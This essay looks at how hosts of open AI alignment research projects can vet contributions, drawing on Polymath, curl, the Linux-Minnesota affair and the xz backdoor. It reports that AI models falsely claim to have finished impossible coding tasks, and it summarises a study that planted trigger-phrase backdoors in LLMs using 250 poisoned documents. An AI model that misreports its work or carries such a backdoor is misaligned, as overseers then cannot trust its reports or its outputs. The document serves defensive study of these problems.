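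The questions are about operations, rules that take any two members of a set and give back a member, as addition does with numbers. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a magma. A law is an equation that holds whichever members you put in, like the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of laws, the participants wanted to know whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

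For example, rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let x ◇ y be the winner of x against y, with x ◇ x = x. The order of the players makes no difference, so the commutative law holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock, so the associative law fails. The same table of winners refutes every other implication from a law that holds in it to one that fails. To show that an implication is true, you need a proof.

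A Polymath project relies on people to review contributions and fit them together, which nobody could do for 22 million statements. The participants instead put their proofs into a shared repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, and wrote them in Lean, the proof assistant. A contribution went through these steps:

1. The organisers posted a task, often after somebody had suggested it on the project's chat forum.
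2. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it, and a script made sure that only one person held it at a time. Contributors who got stuck could give a task back.
3. The contributor wrote the proof and submitted it as a proposed change to the repository.
4. Software compiled the project and checked the proofs again, while other people reviewed the change.
5. If there were no problems, the organisers merged it.

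In an earlier project, Tao kept the list of claimed tasks by hand, which took a lot of time. The group writing out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has since adopted the automated system.

Computers found most of the answers as well as checking them. One search went through all 4.3 billion operations on sets of two to four members in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these operations refuted 13,632,566 implications, or about 98 per cent of all the false ones. (Sets of five members have about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, too many to try.) For true implications, participants used automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by themselves. Only 10,657 true implications needed a direct proof, because the rest follow by symmetry or by chaining (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). The theorem provers were much better at writing proofs than the language models then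 available to the public, which some participants had hoped would write many of them.

The participants finished on 14 April 2025, about seven months after the launch. About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Roughly two dozen of the false ones needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

Many of the participants' informal proofs contained serious errors. On a blog, another participant would have had to notice each error. A faulty Lean proof fails to compile, whoever wrote it, so the contributor can try again without taking up anyone else's time.

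Some participants also trained a small neural network to predict the answers. It was right on 99.7 per cent of the pairs of laws it had not seen in training. At that rate it would get about 66,000 answers wrong over the whole set, and the score doesn't show which ones. The network might have worked out the test answers by chaining together answers from the training pairs, so the participants trained it again on half a per cent of the pairs, probably too few for that. It still got 98.9 per cent right.

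Lean checks a proof against the statement its author wrote down, so a valid proof is useless if that statement is wrong. The maintainers therefore had to read the definitions and statements. Partly because they expected some contributors to use AI tools, they also ran extra programs to catch proofs that exploited loopholes. They banned a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler. Scripts that nobody had formally verified chained the proved implications together to cover the full 22 million.

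All this took a good deal of skilled work from maintainers, who wrote tasks, helped newcomers, repaired scripts and reviewed code. Bolan and colleagues advise anyone who copies the project to have such a team before inviting contributors. Their own team was too small at first. The participants built a theory of one basic structure before they noticed that Lean's standard library already had it, and by then it was not worth redoing the work.

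A correct proof may also teach people very little. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, complains that AI systems often produce cryptic, needlessly complicated solutions that are awful to read even when they are right. Bolan and colleagues suspect they missed some more interesting proofs because they used theorem provers so early. This matters less when participants only need to use a result than when they want to understand why it holds.

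### When people do the checking

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a long manuscript in which he claimed to prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Mathematicians and computer scientists examined the manuscript together in blog comments and on the Polymath wiki, although the effort was never an official Polymath project.

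One of their objections was that the argument seemed to apply equally well to XORSAT, a related problem that computers can solve quickly. If an argument would also prove that an easy problem is hard, it must contain a mistake, and readers can reject it before finding the mistake. Looking for such a case is often the easiest way to test a long argument. According to Polymath, the participants ended with a strong consensus that the errors were unlikely to be fixable. That was enough reason to stop building on the proof, even though they could not rule out a repair.

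Deolalikar got this attention because he tackled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A stranger who posts a hundred-page argument about alignment may not find any careful readers.

Emmanuel Kowalski meant to look through the 163-page draft of the Polymath8 paper quickly, but he finds it hard to read papers that way and ended up checking every line. He also recomputed every numerical constant, without copying and pasting. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake, and none of the numbers had to change. The journal's referees, who were extremely thorough, then found a few slips he had missed.

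Kowalski thought this was an exceptionally small number of errors. He worried that in long papers without a host like Tao, loosely organised authors would write the sections independently and none would fully master every part. Open collaboration tends to produce such papers because people can join by working on one piece. Participants in the Equational Theories Project largely avoided the problem because each piece had an exact statement that others could use without knowing how its author had proved it.

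### What a proof leaves open in alignment

A proof assistant could check Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking, but not whether their definition of power matches the kind of power people worry about. A definition that misses its purpose usually leads to a dull theorem in mathematics, but in alignment it can lead people to trust a system they shouldn't.

Sometimes nobody has a definition to start from. ARC lists "something to align to" among the ingredients its research programme still needs. It means a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are. The function could be slow and impractical, but somebody would have to write it down.

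John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point. Suppose an AI system gives you a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for you, judged by your own long-term values. You could check every step and still not know whether to buy the fridge, because you don't understand your values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

### Is judging research easier than producing it?

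If alignment research is much easier to judge than to produce, a few good reviewers can supervise many strangers. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether it is, mostly with AI agents in mind rather than human volunteers.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that in most fields judging work is easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also gave the example of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours altogether. Yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time.

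That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike's other argument is harder to dismiss. If people can't judge alignment research, the field is in trouble even without AI, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others.

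Paul Christiano had taken the same side earlier that year, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Wentworth thinks that examples in which checking is easier than solving are a biased sample. NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP doesn't show that checking is generally easier than solving, though people who believe it often conclude this. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022) gives an example in which checking is harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth suspects that everyday examples are biased in a similar way, because people mostly outsource work that is easy to judge.

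Christiano replied in the comments that nobody has to accept every program. You can send back one that you can't make sense of and ask for another. Hosts of open projects can do the same, and ask contributors for arguments that a reader can follow. The Equational Theories Project applied an extreme version of this standard, since Lean rejects even a correct proof if a step is missing. However, a host who insists on checkable work will turn away some good ideas whose authors can't yet explain them.

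The two men also disagree about how much a reviewer has to catch. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he thinks, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A careful reader may well miss a flaw that someone chose because it is hard to see. Christiano accepts that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender must watch everywhere, but he points out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once shown it.

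Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice the cases that had fooled them. Another commenter said that confirming a reported flaw is a different task from confirming that no flaws are left. Both objections seem right, but Christiano's point still helps a host. The host can accept criticism from strangers much more safely than proposals, because others can check a claimed mistake by looking at that one place.

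A proposal can also mislead reviewers unintentionally. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), a proposal to have AI do alignment research, argued that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. A host who picks the most convincing of several hundred comments faces the same problem.

Judges must also know what to look for. Wentworth claims in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't thought to check when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to miss faults in the same way. One commenter, however, reported that learning more about popular products mostly revealed good decisions they had not appreciated.

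The last disagreement is about feedback from the real world. Leike said he did not know how much easier it would be to judge work than to produce it without any such feedback, for example if reviewers had to assess code without running it. Christiano agrees that companies may be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures might not force anyone to notice a mistake in time. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments before then.

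Later writers have mostly narrowed the question. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and is more optimistic about automating those. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that people can still review what today's models do, but that this will stop working once systems are smarter than their reviewers. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), AI agents in programming now produce complex solutions easily, and checking those solutions reliably has become harder than producing them, even though reviewers can run the code.

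### Research tasks that are hard to supervise

The most detailed recent case for pessimism is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

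They argue that assessing whether an advanced AI system is safe requires at least two such tasks. Researchers can't release the system in a dangerous setting to see what happens, so they measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and must then decide what they can infer from the result about its behaviour elsewhere. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be connected. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all rest on the same assumption and it has a one in ten chance of being false.

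Scientists in other fields make such mistakes too, but usually correct them over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on correcting their mistakes in time, because an overly favourable assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

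They expect the problem to be worse when AI agents do the research, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For instance, an agent might name the file for a scheming test scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same errors. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. In OpenAI's tests on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases.

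Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss serious errors in alignment research, so the size of the problem is unclear. They propose experiments that would help, using tasks that only experts find easy to judge. Researchers could then test which review procedures bring non-experts closer to the experts' answers. Hosts could also use the results to judge how far to trust a crowd of volunteers to review its own work.

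An open project can draw on people with different training. They are less likely to make the same mistake than ten copies of one model, so their agreement is better evidence that a contribution is correct. That evidence is weaker if they all use the same few models to do their thinking.

### Two claims compared

Suppose a stranger posts one claim that a new estimator beats sampling on ARC's random networks and another that a new training method makes a language model honest.

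You could state the claim about the estimator as a theorem that, for networks of a given size with random weights, the estimator's average squared error is lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. The proof might be very difficult, but everyone would know what it had to prove. To prove a claim about honesty, you would first need to define honesty. A natural definition is that the model says only what it believes, but nobody knows how to define a language model's beliefs precisely enough for Lean. You could instead define honesty as giving the right answers to a fixed list of questions, but then the proof would cover only those questions.

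Hidden tests settle the claim about the estimator for most practical purposes. Anyone can generate new random networks, run both methods and compare the errors, as AIcrowd does in its private re-run. A model's score on hidden questions is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model that only says what people would believe can score just as well. This is the problem behind ARC's ELK contest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues had agents train models against deception and nine other faults. They acknowledge a related limitation, that their benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

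Someone looking for counterexamples to the estimator could try different depths and widths until sampling does better. That would not refute the original claim, but it would show where the claim stops being true. For a method meant to train honest models, a single clear lie from the trained model refutes the claim that the method always works, and a newcomer could find one in an evening. They would have to show that the model had the correct information, since otherwise it may only have made a mistake. If nobody finds a lie, the model may be honest, or people may not have asked the right questions.

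Another contestant can replicate the estimator result by writing the program again from its description and comparing scores. Replicating the honesty result costs more because it requires repeating the training, preferably on a different model. A successful replication would show that the improvement on the test was not a fluke. But if the test rewards answers that merely sound honest, the second team will get the same misleading result.

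We need an expert's opinion to decide whether the estimator teaches us anything about neural networks, but not to find out whether it beats sampling. When the question is honesty, experts must make the main decision by judging what the test scores, failed searches for lies and replications show together. Bowkis and colleagues think people do this kind of task badly.

A host can make strangers' contributions easier to check by asking for narrower claims. A contributor might claim that a method reduces the rate of false answers to a particular set of questions by 20 percentage points in two named models. Anyone with enough computing power can check that. The host and core participants can argue separately about whether the models have become more honest, and publish their reasons so that newcomers can look for mistakes.

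## Careless and hostile contributors

A host who asks for narrow claims still has to find time to check them, and some people who send them aren't trying to be right. Vetting means deciding whether others can safely build on a contribution or trust the person who made it. A host must handle at least five types of contributor, and a response that works for one may be useless against another.

| Contributor | What they do | What a host can do |
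|---|---|---|
| Honestly mistaken | Post a wrong idea or a faulty result in good faith | Explain the error and invite another try |
| Sender of unchecked AI text | Post something long and plausible that they haven't checked and may not understand | Ask for a short explanation in their own words, and something that runs, before reading the rest |
| Gamer of a score | Raise the score without improving what it is supposed to measure | Re-run entries on hidden tests and close loopholes |
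| Holder of false identities | Use several accounts to fake agreement or apply pressure | Weigh the arguments and ignore how many accounts repeat them |
| Patient saboteur | Do useful work until people stop checking it, then do harm | Keep reviewing everybody's work, however long they have been around |

Honest mistakes are the most common problem and the least worrying. Polymath's rules invite wrong ideas, and a host who treated each one as possible sabotage would soon receive few ideas. Patience helps a beginner, but it is wasted on somebody who pastes the host's objections into a chatbot and posts the reply. That person can produce another page in seconds, and the host may need an hour to answer it.

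### Why Polymath had so little trouble

Polymath's organisers never vetted contributors. Under the polymath blog's rules, moderators did little more than fix badly formatted comments and open and close threads.

The abuses on record are small. The blog had buttons for marking comments as useful or in need of work, and some readers used them to show which comments they liked. In 2017 an academic complained that two people had published a paper that drew on a project's public discussion. Tao replied, much as Gowers had in 2009, that the public record shows who had an idea first. The blog's spam filter caused a separate problem in August 2009, when it held back comments from a genuine participant, who guessed that he posted too often, wrote too much and included too many links. Tao could find no setting on the polymath blog to make the filter less strict.

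Three conditions probably kept hostility down. The stakes were low, since nobody was paying for results and a false lemma would only have been corrected. The community was small and mostly expert. Nielsen, in *update on the polymath project*, counted about 14 people who had made substantive mathematical contributions in the first week of Polymath1. Readers could also see errors, so anyone who planted a mistake would have had to get it past experts who were about to use the result.

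The stakes are higher in alignment research than in Polymath's mathematics. Contests offer money, and research on whether a model is safe can affect whether a company releases it. Somebody could profit if a weak safety test became standard. Readers can find a gap in a proof, but they may never learn that an experimenter left out the runs that went badly. The community is still fairly small, but strangers can post on its forums. Since 2009, it has also become possible to produce a plausible research post in a minute. That change affects any new Polymath project in mathematics too.

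Open-source software is a better guide to what the host of an alignment project might face. Its developers also accept work from strangers, but their mistakes can harm millions of users, and people have tried to exploit that.

### curl and the cost of reading

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Outsiders report possible security flaws to its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the program, and for years the project paid a bounty for real ones. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described what reading the reports involves. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, three or four arrived each week, and a security team of seven assessed them. Most did not describe a security problem at all. Even so, an assessment could take anything from hours to several days and usually needed more than one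 person.

AI-written junk reports increased sharply during 2025. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and an invented debugging session. The maintainers ended the bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

By April the junk had almost stopped, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos*. Better AI models probably contributed more to this than the end of the bounty, since developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Ending the bounty may still have helped, because people no longer had a financial reason to submit reports they hadn't checked.

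The good reports were then harder to deal with than the junk. About 15 or 16 per cent of reports now described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the rest described an ordinary bug. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that about ten a day had come in over a weekend and the days after it, roughly twenty times the rate a year earlier. If each report takes four hours of work, ten a day is full-time work for five people.

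On 5 November, a single automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl, 44 of them of low severity. It came from a scanning service run by Anthropic that curl's maintainers had signed up for (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg thinks people who advise him to ignore such reports are out of date. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI, and that they are typically accurate but are far too long and don't distinguish well between bugs and vulnerabilities.

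The team responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Since 26 October, it has also required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, a change announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). The maintainers hope more people will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

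Overloaded experts moved part of their work towards something like the Polymath format because they needed more readers. An alignment host who plans only for junk may be unprepared for several hundred reasonable contributions that each deserve an hour of review.

### The University of Minnesota and Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether developers of the Linux operating system would notice deliberately faulty patches (proposed changes to the code). They sent the patches under invented names and told none of the reviewers. According to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), they sent four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and none got past review.

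This is mildly encouraging about review, but three faulty patches is a very small sample. If reviewers caught only 37 per cent of such patches, they would still catch all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The following April, another project at the university sent five more patches. The university says these were honest, though superfluous and of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, assumed they were in bad faith too, as a reader points out in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). He banned the entire university from contributing.

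Developers then went back over everything they had accepted from the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for 435 changes:

| Result of the second review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later changes | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
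| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

None of the planted faults got through, but at least 39 honest mistakes did. A host should probably worry more about honest mistakes than about sabotage, since mistakes do the same damage and are far more common. Better review would catch some of both.

The clean-up took much more work than the offence. Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers for their help, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Once people stop trusting a contributor, they have to recheck all of that person's work, including the good work.

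The ban also affected people who had done nothing wrong. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman was still describing commits from the university's addresses as made in bad faith. The developer Pavel Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, replied that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the Linux community owed the university an apology as well. An alignment host could easily make the same mistake, because a careless experiment and a dishonest one may look the same from outside.

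There was nothing wrong with wanting to know how well reviewers catch planted errors. A project could test its own reviewers this way if they agreed beforehand and someone made sure that no planted error was ever used.

### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz Utils shows that a patient saboteur can gain a central role in an open project. xz Utils is a set of free file-compression tools that many versions of Linux depend on. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone calling themselves Jia Tan took over much of that work.

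Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and then more, all of which look fine in retrospect. From April 2022, two other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project", but the complaints continued. The two accounts' addresses seem never to have appeared anywhere else, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

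By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published their first release. The Intercept (2024) notes that as co-maintainer Tan no longer needed anyone's approval. In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, discovered it in late March, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux.

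Vetting each contribution separately would not have exposed Tan early on, because the early contributions were good. Judging Tan by track record would have made things worse, because by 2023 Tan had a better record than almost anyone else connected with xz and used the trust it earned to carry out the attack.

The false identities only had to make an exhausted maintainer feel that his users were losing patience, and two accounts seem to have been enough. An alignment project host who is several hundred comments behind would be open to the same pressure, and might welcome a helpful regular's offer to take over some of the reviewing.

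### A few bad documents in a large pile

Some alignment projects would collect data instead of code or ideas. For instance, volunteers might write examples of honest answers, and the project would train a model on them. A large collection may not be safe, even though any one person's bad examples would be a tiny share of it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of every size they tested. The models were meant to write gibberish whenever they met a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed a fixed number of corrupted documents into the training text. A hundred documents were too few. The largest model had read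 more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage at which a volunteer project would most likely work. The number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

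These findings don't show that a stranger could corrupt a commercial model this way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the hidden behaviour would survive the safety training that companies normally apply, and another hidden behaviour they studied gradually weakened with further training on clean text. They also studied only a few simple behaviours.

The result weakens spot checks as a defence. Suppose a project collects a million examples, 250 of them corrupted, and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random. The reviewer has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one corrupted example (1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰), and may take it for an honest mistake. A host could limit each account to 50 examples, but somebody with five accounts could still supply all 250.

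### What has happened in alignment so far

Three of the five kinds of contributor have already appeared in open alignment work. Honest mistakes are routine. Unchecked AI text is common enough that LessWrong and the EA Forum, another site where people discuss AI safety, have adopted policies on it. Score gaming has occurred, at least in a mild form. A contestant in ARC's challenge used a flaw in the compute counter to climb the leaderboard before reporting it.

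No case of false identity or patient sabotage in an open alignment project seems to be public, so the argument for expecting them rests on what has happened in open-source software and on the stakes. The lack of public cases is not very reassuring, because successful sabotage would go undetected. A reader on LWN made this point about the Minnesota patches, saying that someone with really bad intentions would not have published a paper about them.

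But Tan spent more than two years on the sabotage, and few people would put that much effort into misleading a comment thread about a conceptual problem, where others will argue with every step. Code for testing models, or shared training data, would be a more attractive target if several companies relied on it. So a host can run an ordinary discussion with very little security and keep the stricter measures for anything that other people will install, run or train on.

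### The reviewer's arithmetic

For most hosts, the everyday problem is having too much to read. Suppose a project receives 200 submissions, of which 5 are good, and screens them quickly, perhaps with an AI model or a volunteer who reads the first page. Suppose also that the screen correctly classifies 90 per cent of the good submissions and 90 per cent of the bad ones.

On average, 4.5 of the 5 good submissions pass the screen, as do 19.5 of the 195 bad ones (10 per cent). The host then reviews 24 submissions in full instead of 200, and about 19 per cent of them are good, up from 2.5 per cent. If a full review takes three hours and screening a submission takes five minutes, the total review time falls from 600 hours to about 89.

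So many submissions are bad that even when a screen judges nine out of ten correctly, four-fifths of the submissions it accepts are bad. It also rejects one good contribution in ten.

| 200 submissions | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Full reviews | Share of reviews that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good | 4.5 | 19.5 | 24 | 19% |
| 30 good | 27 | 17 | 44 | 61% |
| 5 good, and 20 of the bad ones written to pass | 4.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 11% |

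The second row uses roughly the share of real vulnerabilities among curl's reports. In that row, the screen greatly improves the quality of the remaining submissions but saves less work, because most of them deserve attention.

The calculation starts to go wrong in the last row, because the 90 per cent figure comes from past submissions, mostly by people who weren't trying to beat the screen. It doesn't measure how well the screen catches someone who has studied it. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, a person who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the screen is an AI tool that anyone can use, they can revise their text at home until it passes and then submit it once. The screen's error rate for them is then close to 100 per cent. An honest newcomer who doesn't know how the screen works and submits once still fails one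 time in ten, so the screen rejects honest newcomers more often than opponents who prepare this way.

Averages also matter less once harm is possible. The host loses three hours if one more piece of junk passes the screen, but may be worse off than with no screen if a piece of sabotage passes and reviewers check it less carefully because it passed. A screen is useful for deciding what to read first, but passing it should not count as evidence that a contribution is sound.

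It is better for a host to choose a test that people can hardly pass without doing something useful than to keep the criteria secret or change them often, because honest newcomers need to know what to aim for. Stenberg says that producing a working demonstration of a security flaw used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job, and now takes "just a prompt or two". A working demonstration is still worth asking for, because it helps the reviewer whether a person or an AI wrote it. An alignment project could ask for a small experiment that the host can repeat on data the contributor hasn't seen.

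### Defences and their costs to newcomers

Almost every defence makes it harder for an unknown person to take part. Cohen (2026) describes the problem from the point of view of SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers. Its moderators face a queue every day and can't spend long on each paper. Many independent researchers want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance to do so, and giving it leaves the moderators less time for the queue.

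Review that ignores reputation helps newcomers most. Reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading will treat an outsider's result the same as a regular's, and they won't go easier on a saboteur who has earned trust. Proof assistants already check proofs without regard to who wrote them. Human reviewers would lose the time they now save by reading reliable contributors more quickly. Hiding names in a live discussion would also be awkward, since participants need to follow who is answering whom. A host could leave names visible in the thread and use blind review only before a result goes on the wiki for others to build on.

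Granting permissions gradually limits the damage a new person can do. Anyone might comment, people with some accepted work might edit the wiki, and a few might approve changes to shared code. Occasional participants lose very little, because a person with one good counterexample only needs to post it, though somebody who wants to do more has to wait. Slow promotion makes an attack harder, but it didn't prevent the one on xz, so a host should not treat time served as proof of good intentions. curl's limit of two open changes is a useful variant because it applies to everybody, trusted or not.

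Provenance is a record of where a contribution came from. For an experiment, it would include the code, the data, the model and what AI tools did. It is most useful after something has gone wrong. The Linux developers could recheck the university's work because they had a record of who submitted each change. Keeping such records is tedious and would discourage people from posting a quick thought, so it makes sense to ask for records only when others will rely on the result.

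AI use is harder to record accurately. The EA Forum (2026) asked authors to disclose it, but some added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the site has been trying automatic labels based on Pangram, an AI-writing detector that the moderators had found remarkably accurate. A wrong label is unpleasant for an honest author, but the post stays up.

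LessWrong went further with new people. Under its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, parts of which it has since replaced, first-time writers could not use any AI text. Established users could if they vouched for everything and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. These rules returned some of the work to the sender, and they also shut out people who have something to say but write badly. One commenter reported getting 13 upvotes for a comment written with an AI model's help and 1 for an unaided comment in the same discussion. In March 2026, a new member wrote in *a letter to the editor* that they were surprised by how many posts the moderators had rejected as known or suspected AI writing.

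Such rules also depend on being able to tell AI-written text from human writing. In 2025 a commenter on the LessWrong policy, apparently a moderator, thought this would stop being possible within months. Pangram's record suggests that the pessimism was premature, but detection works best on people who aren't trying to avoid it. Knowing that a model wrote something also doesn't tell a host whether it is right. For research, I would rather hosts check whether contributors can answer questions about their work. Stenberg suspects that some people send curl long AI-written explanations because they don't understand the change their agent made.

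A second reviewer is the most direct response to what happened at xz, where one trusted person could approve their own code. If each of two reviewers misses a planted flaw 30 per cent of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because a saboteur picks a flaw that is hard for anyone to see. The reviewers must also be two different people, which a host can't assume if both are known only by usernames. Requiring a second reviewer makes newcomers wait longer and doubles the demand for reviewers' time, the project's scarcest resource, so a host might require one only for changes to shared code and data, whoever makes them, including the host.

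Isolated execution means running a stranger's code on a machine that holds no passwords or private data and can't alter the project's files. curl's automatic test jobs, for example, have read-only access. The project also keeps out files that people can't read as source code, and makes its releases reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild one and confirm that it matches the public code. The malicious release of xz contained a file that was missing from the public code. These measures require almost no extra work from newcomers, and every project that runs other people's programs should adopt them. However, they don't catch a program that runs safely but reports a misleading result.

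Identity checks make it harder to create false identities and harder for a banned person to return. They are also the defence most likely to drive away the people an open project exists to reach. Some contributors have employers who would object, some live where attracting attention is risky, and many won't send a passport to a stranger just to post a comment. A verified name is also weak evidence of good faith. The Minnesota researchers held posts at a real university and could have sent the same patches under their own names. Reviewers can test a counterexample without knowing who found it, but identity checks are easier to justify for the few people who can approve changes or publish a release.

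## Findings that may be unsafe to post in public

An honest participant may post a correct finding that helps somebody do harm. Reviewers can correct mistakes and remove planted flaws, but they can't make such a finding safe, and every reader who confirms it makes it more useful to someone who would misuse it.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this problem its usual name. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Information hazards are therefore a separate problem from errors and from false material planted by hostile contributors.

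Bostrom separates specific data, such as the blueprint for a bomb, from general ideas, which a well-prepared person can develop without being given the details. He adds that drawing attention to information that is already published can make it more dangerous, because an adversary learns which of many possibilities to pursue. AI agents have probably made it easier to work out the details from a general idea. Agents like those of Chen and colleagues can turn a suggestion into a trained model within hours. Agents also make it more likely that somebody else will soon have the same idea, so withholding it delays its use for less time.

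Alignment researchers mostly worry about publishing two types of finding. One shows how to make an existing model misbehave, so people could exploit it now. The other helps developers build more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them.

### Why Polymath makes this harder

Polymath participants post half-formed, unreviewed ideas, often without knowing where those ideas lead. Participants may also combine several harmless comments into a hazardous result that none of them foresaw.

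The public record that protects people's claims to their ideas also keeps those ideas available to everyone else. A host can delete a comment but not other people's copies of it, and deleting it may attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### MIRI and Conjecture

AI researchers normally post their papers online before anyone has reviewed them. In November 2018, however, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, stopped publishing most of its research. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this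 the most extreme reaction to dangerous research that its reporters had seen.

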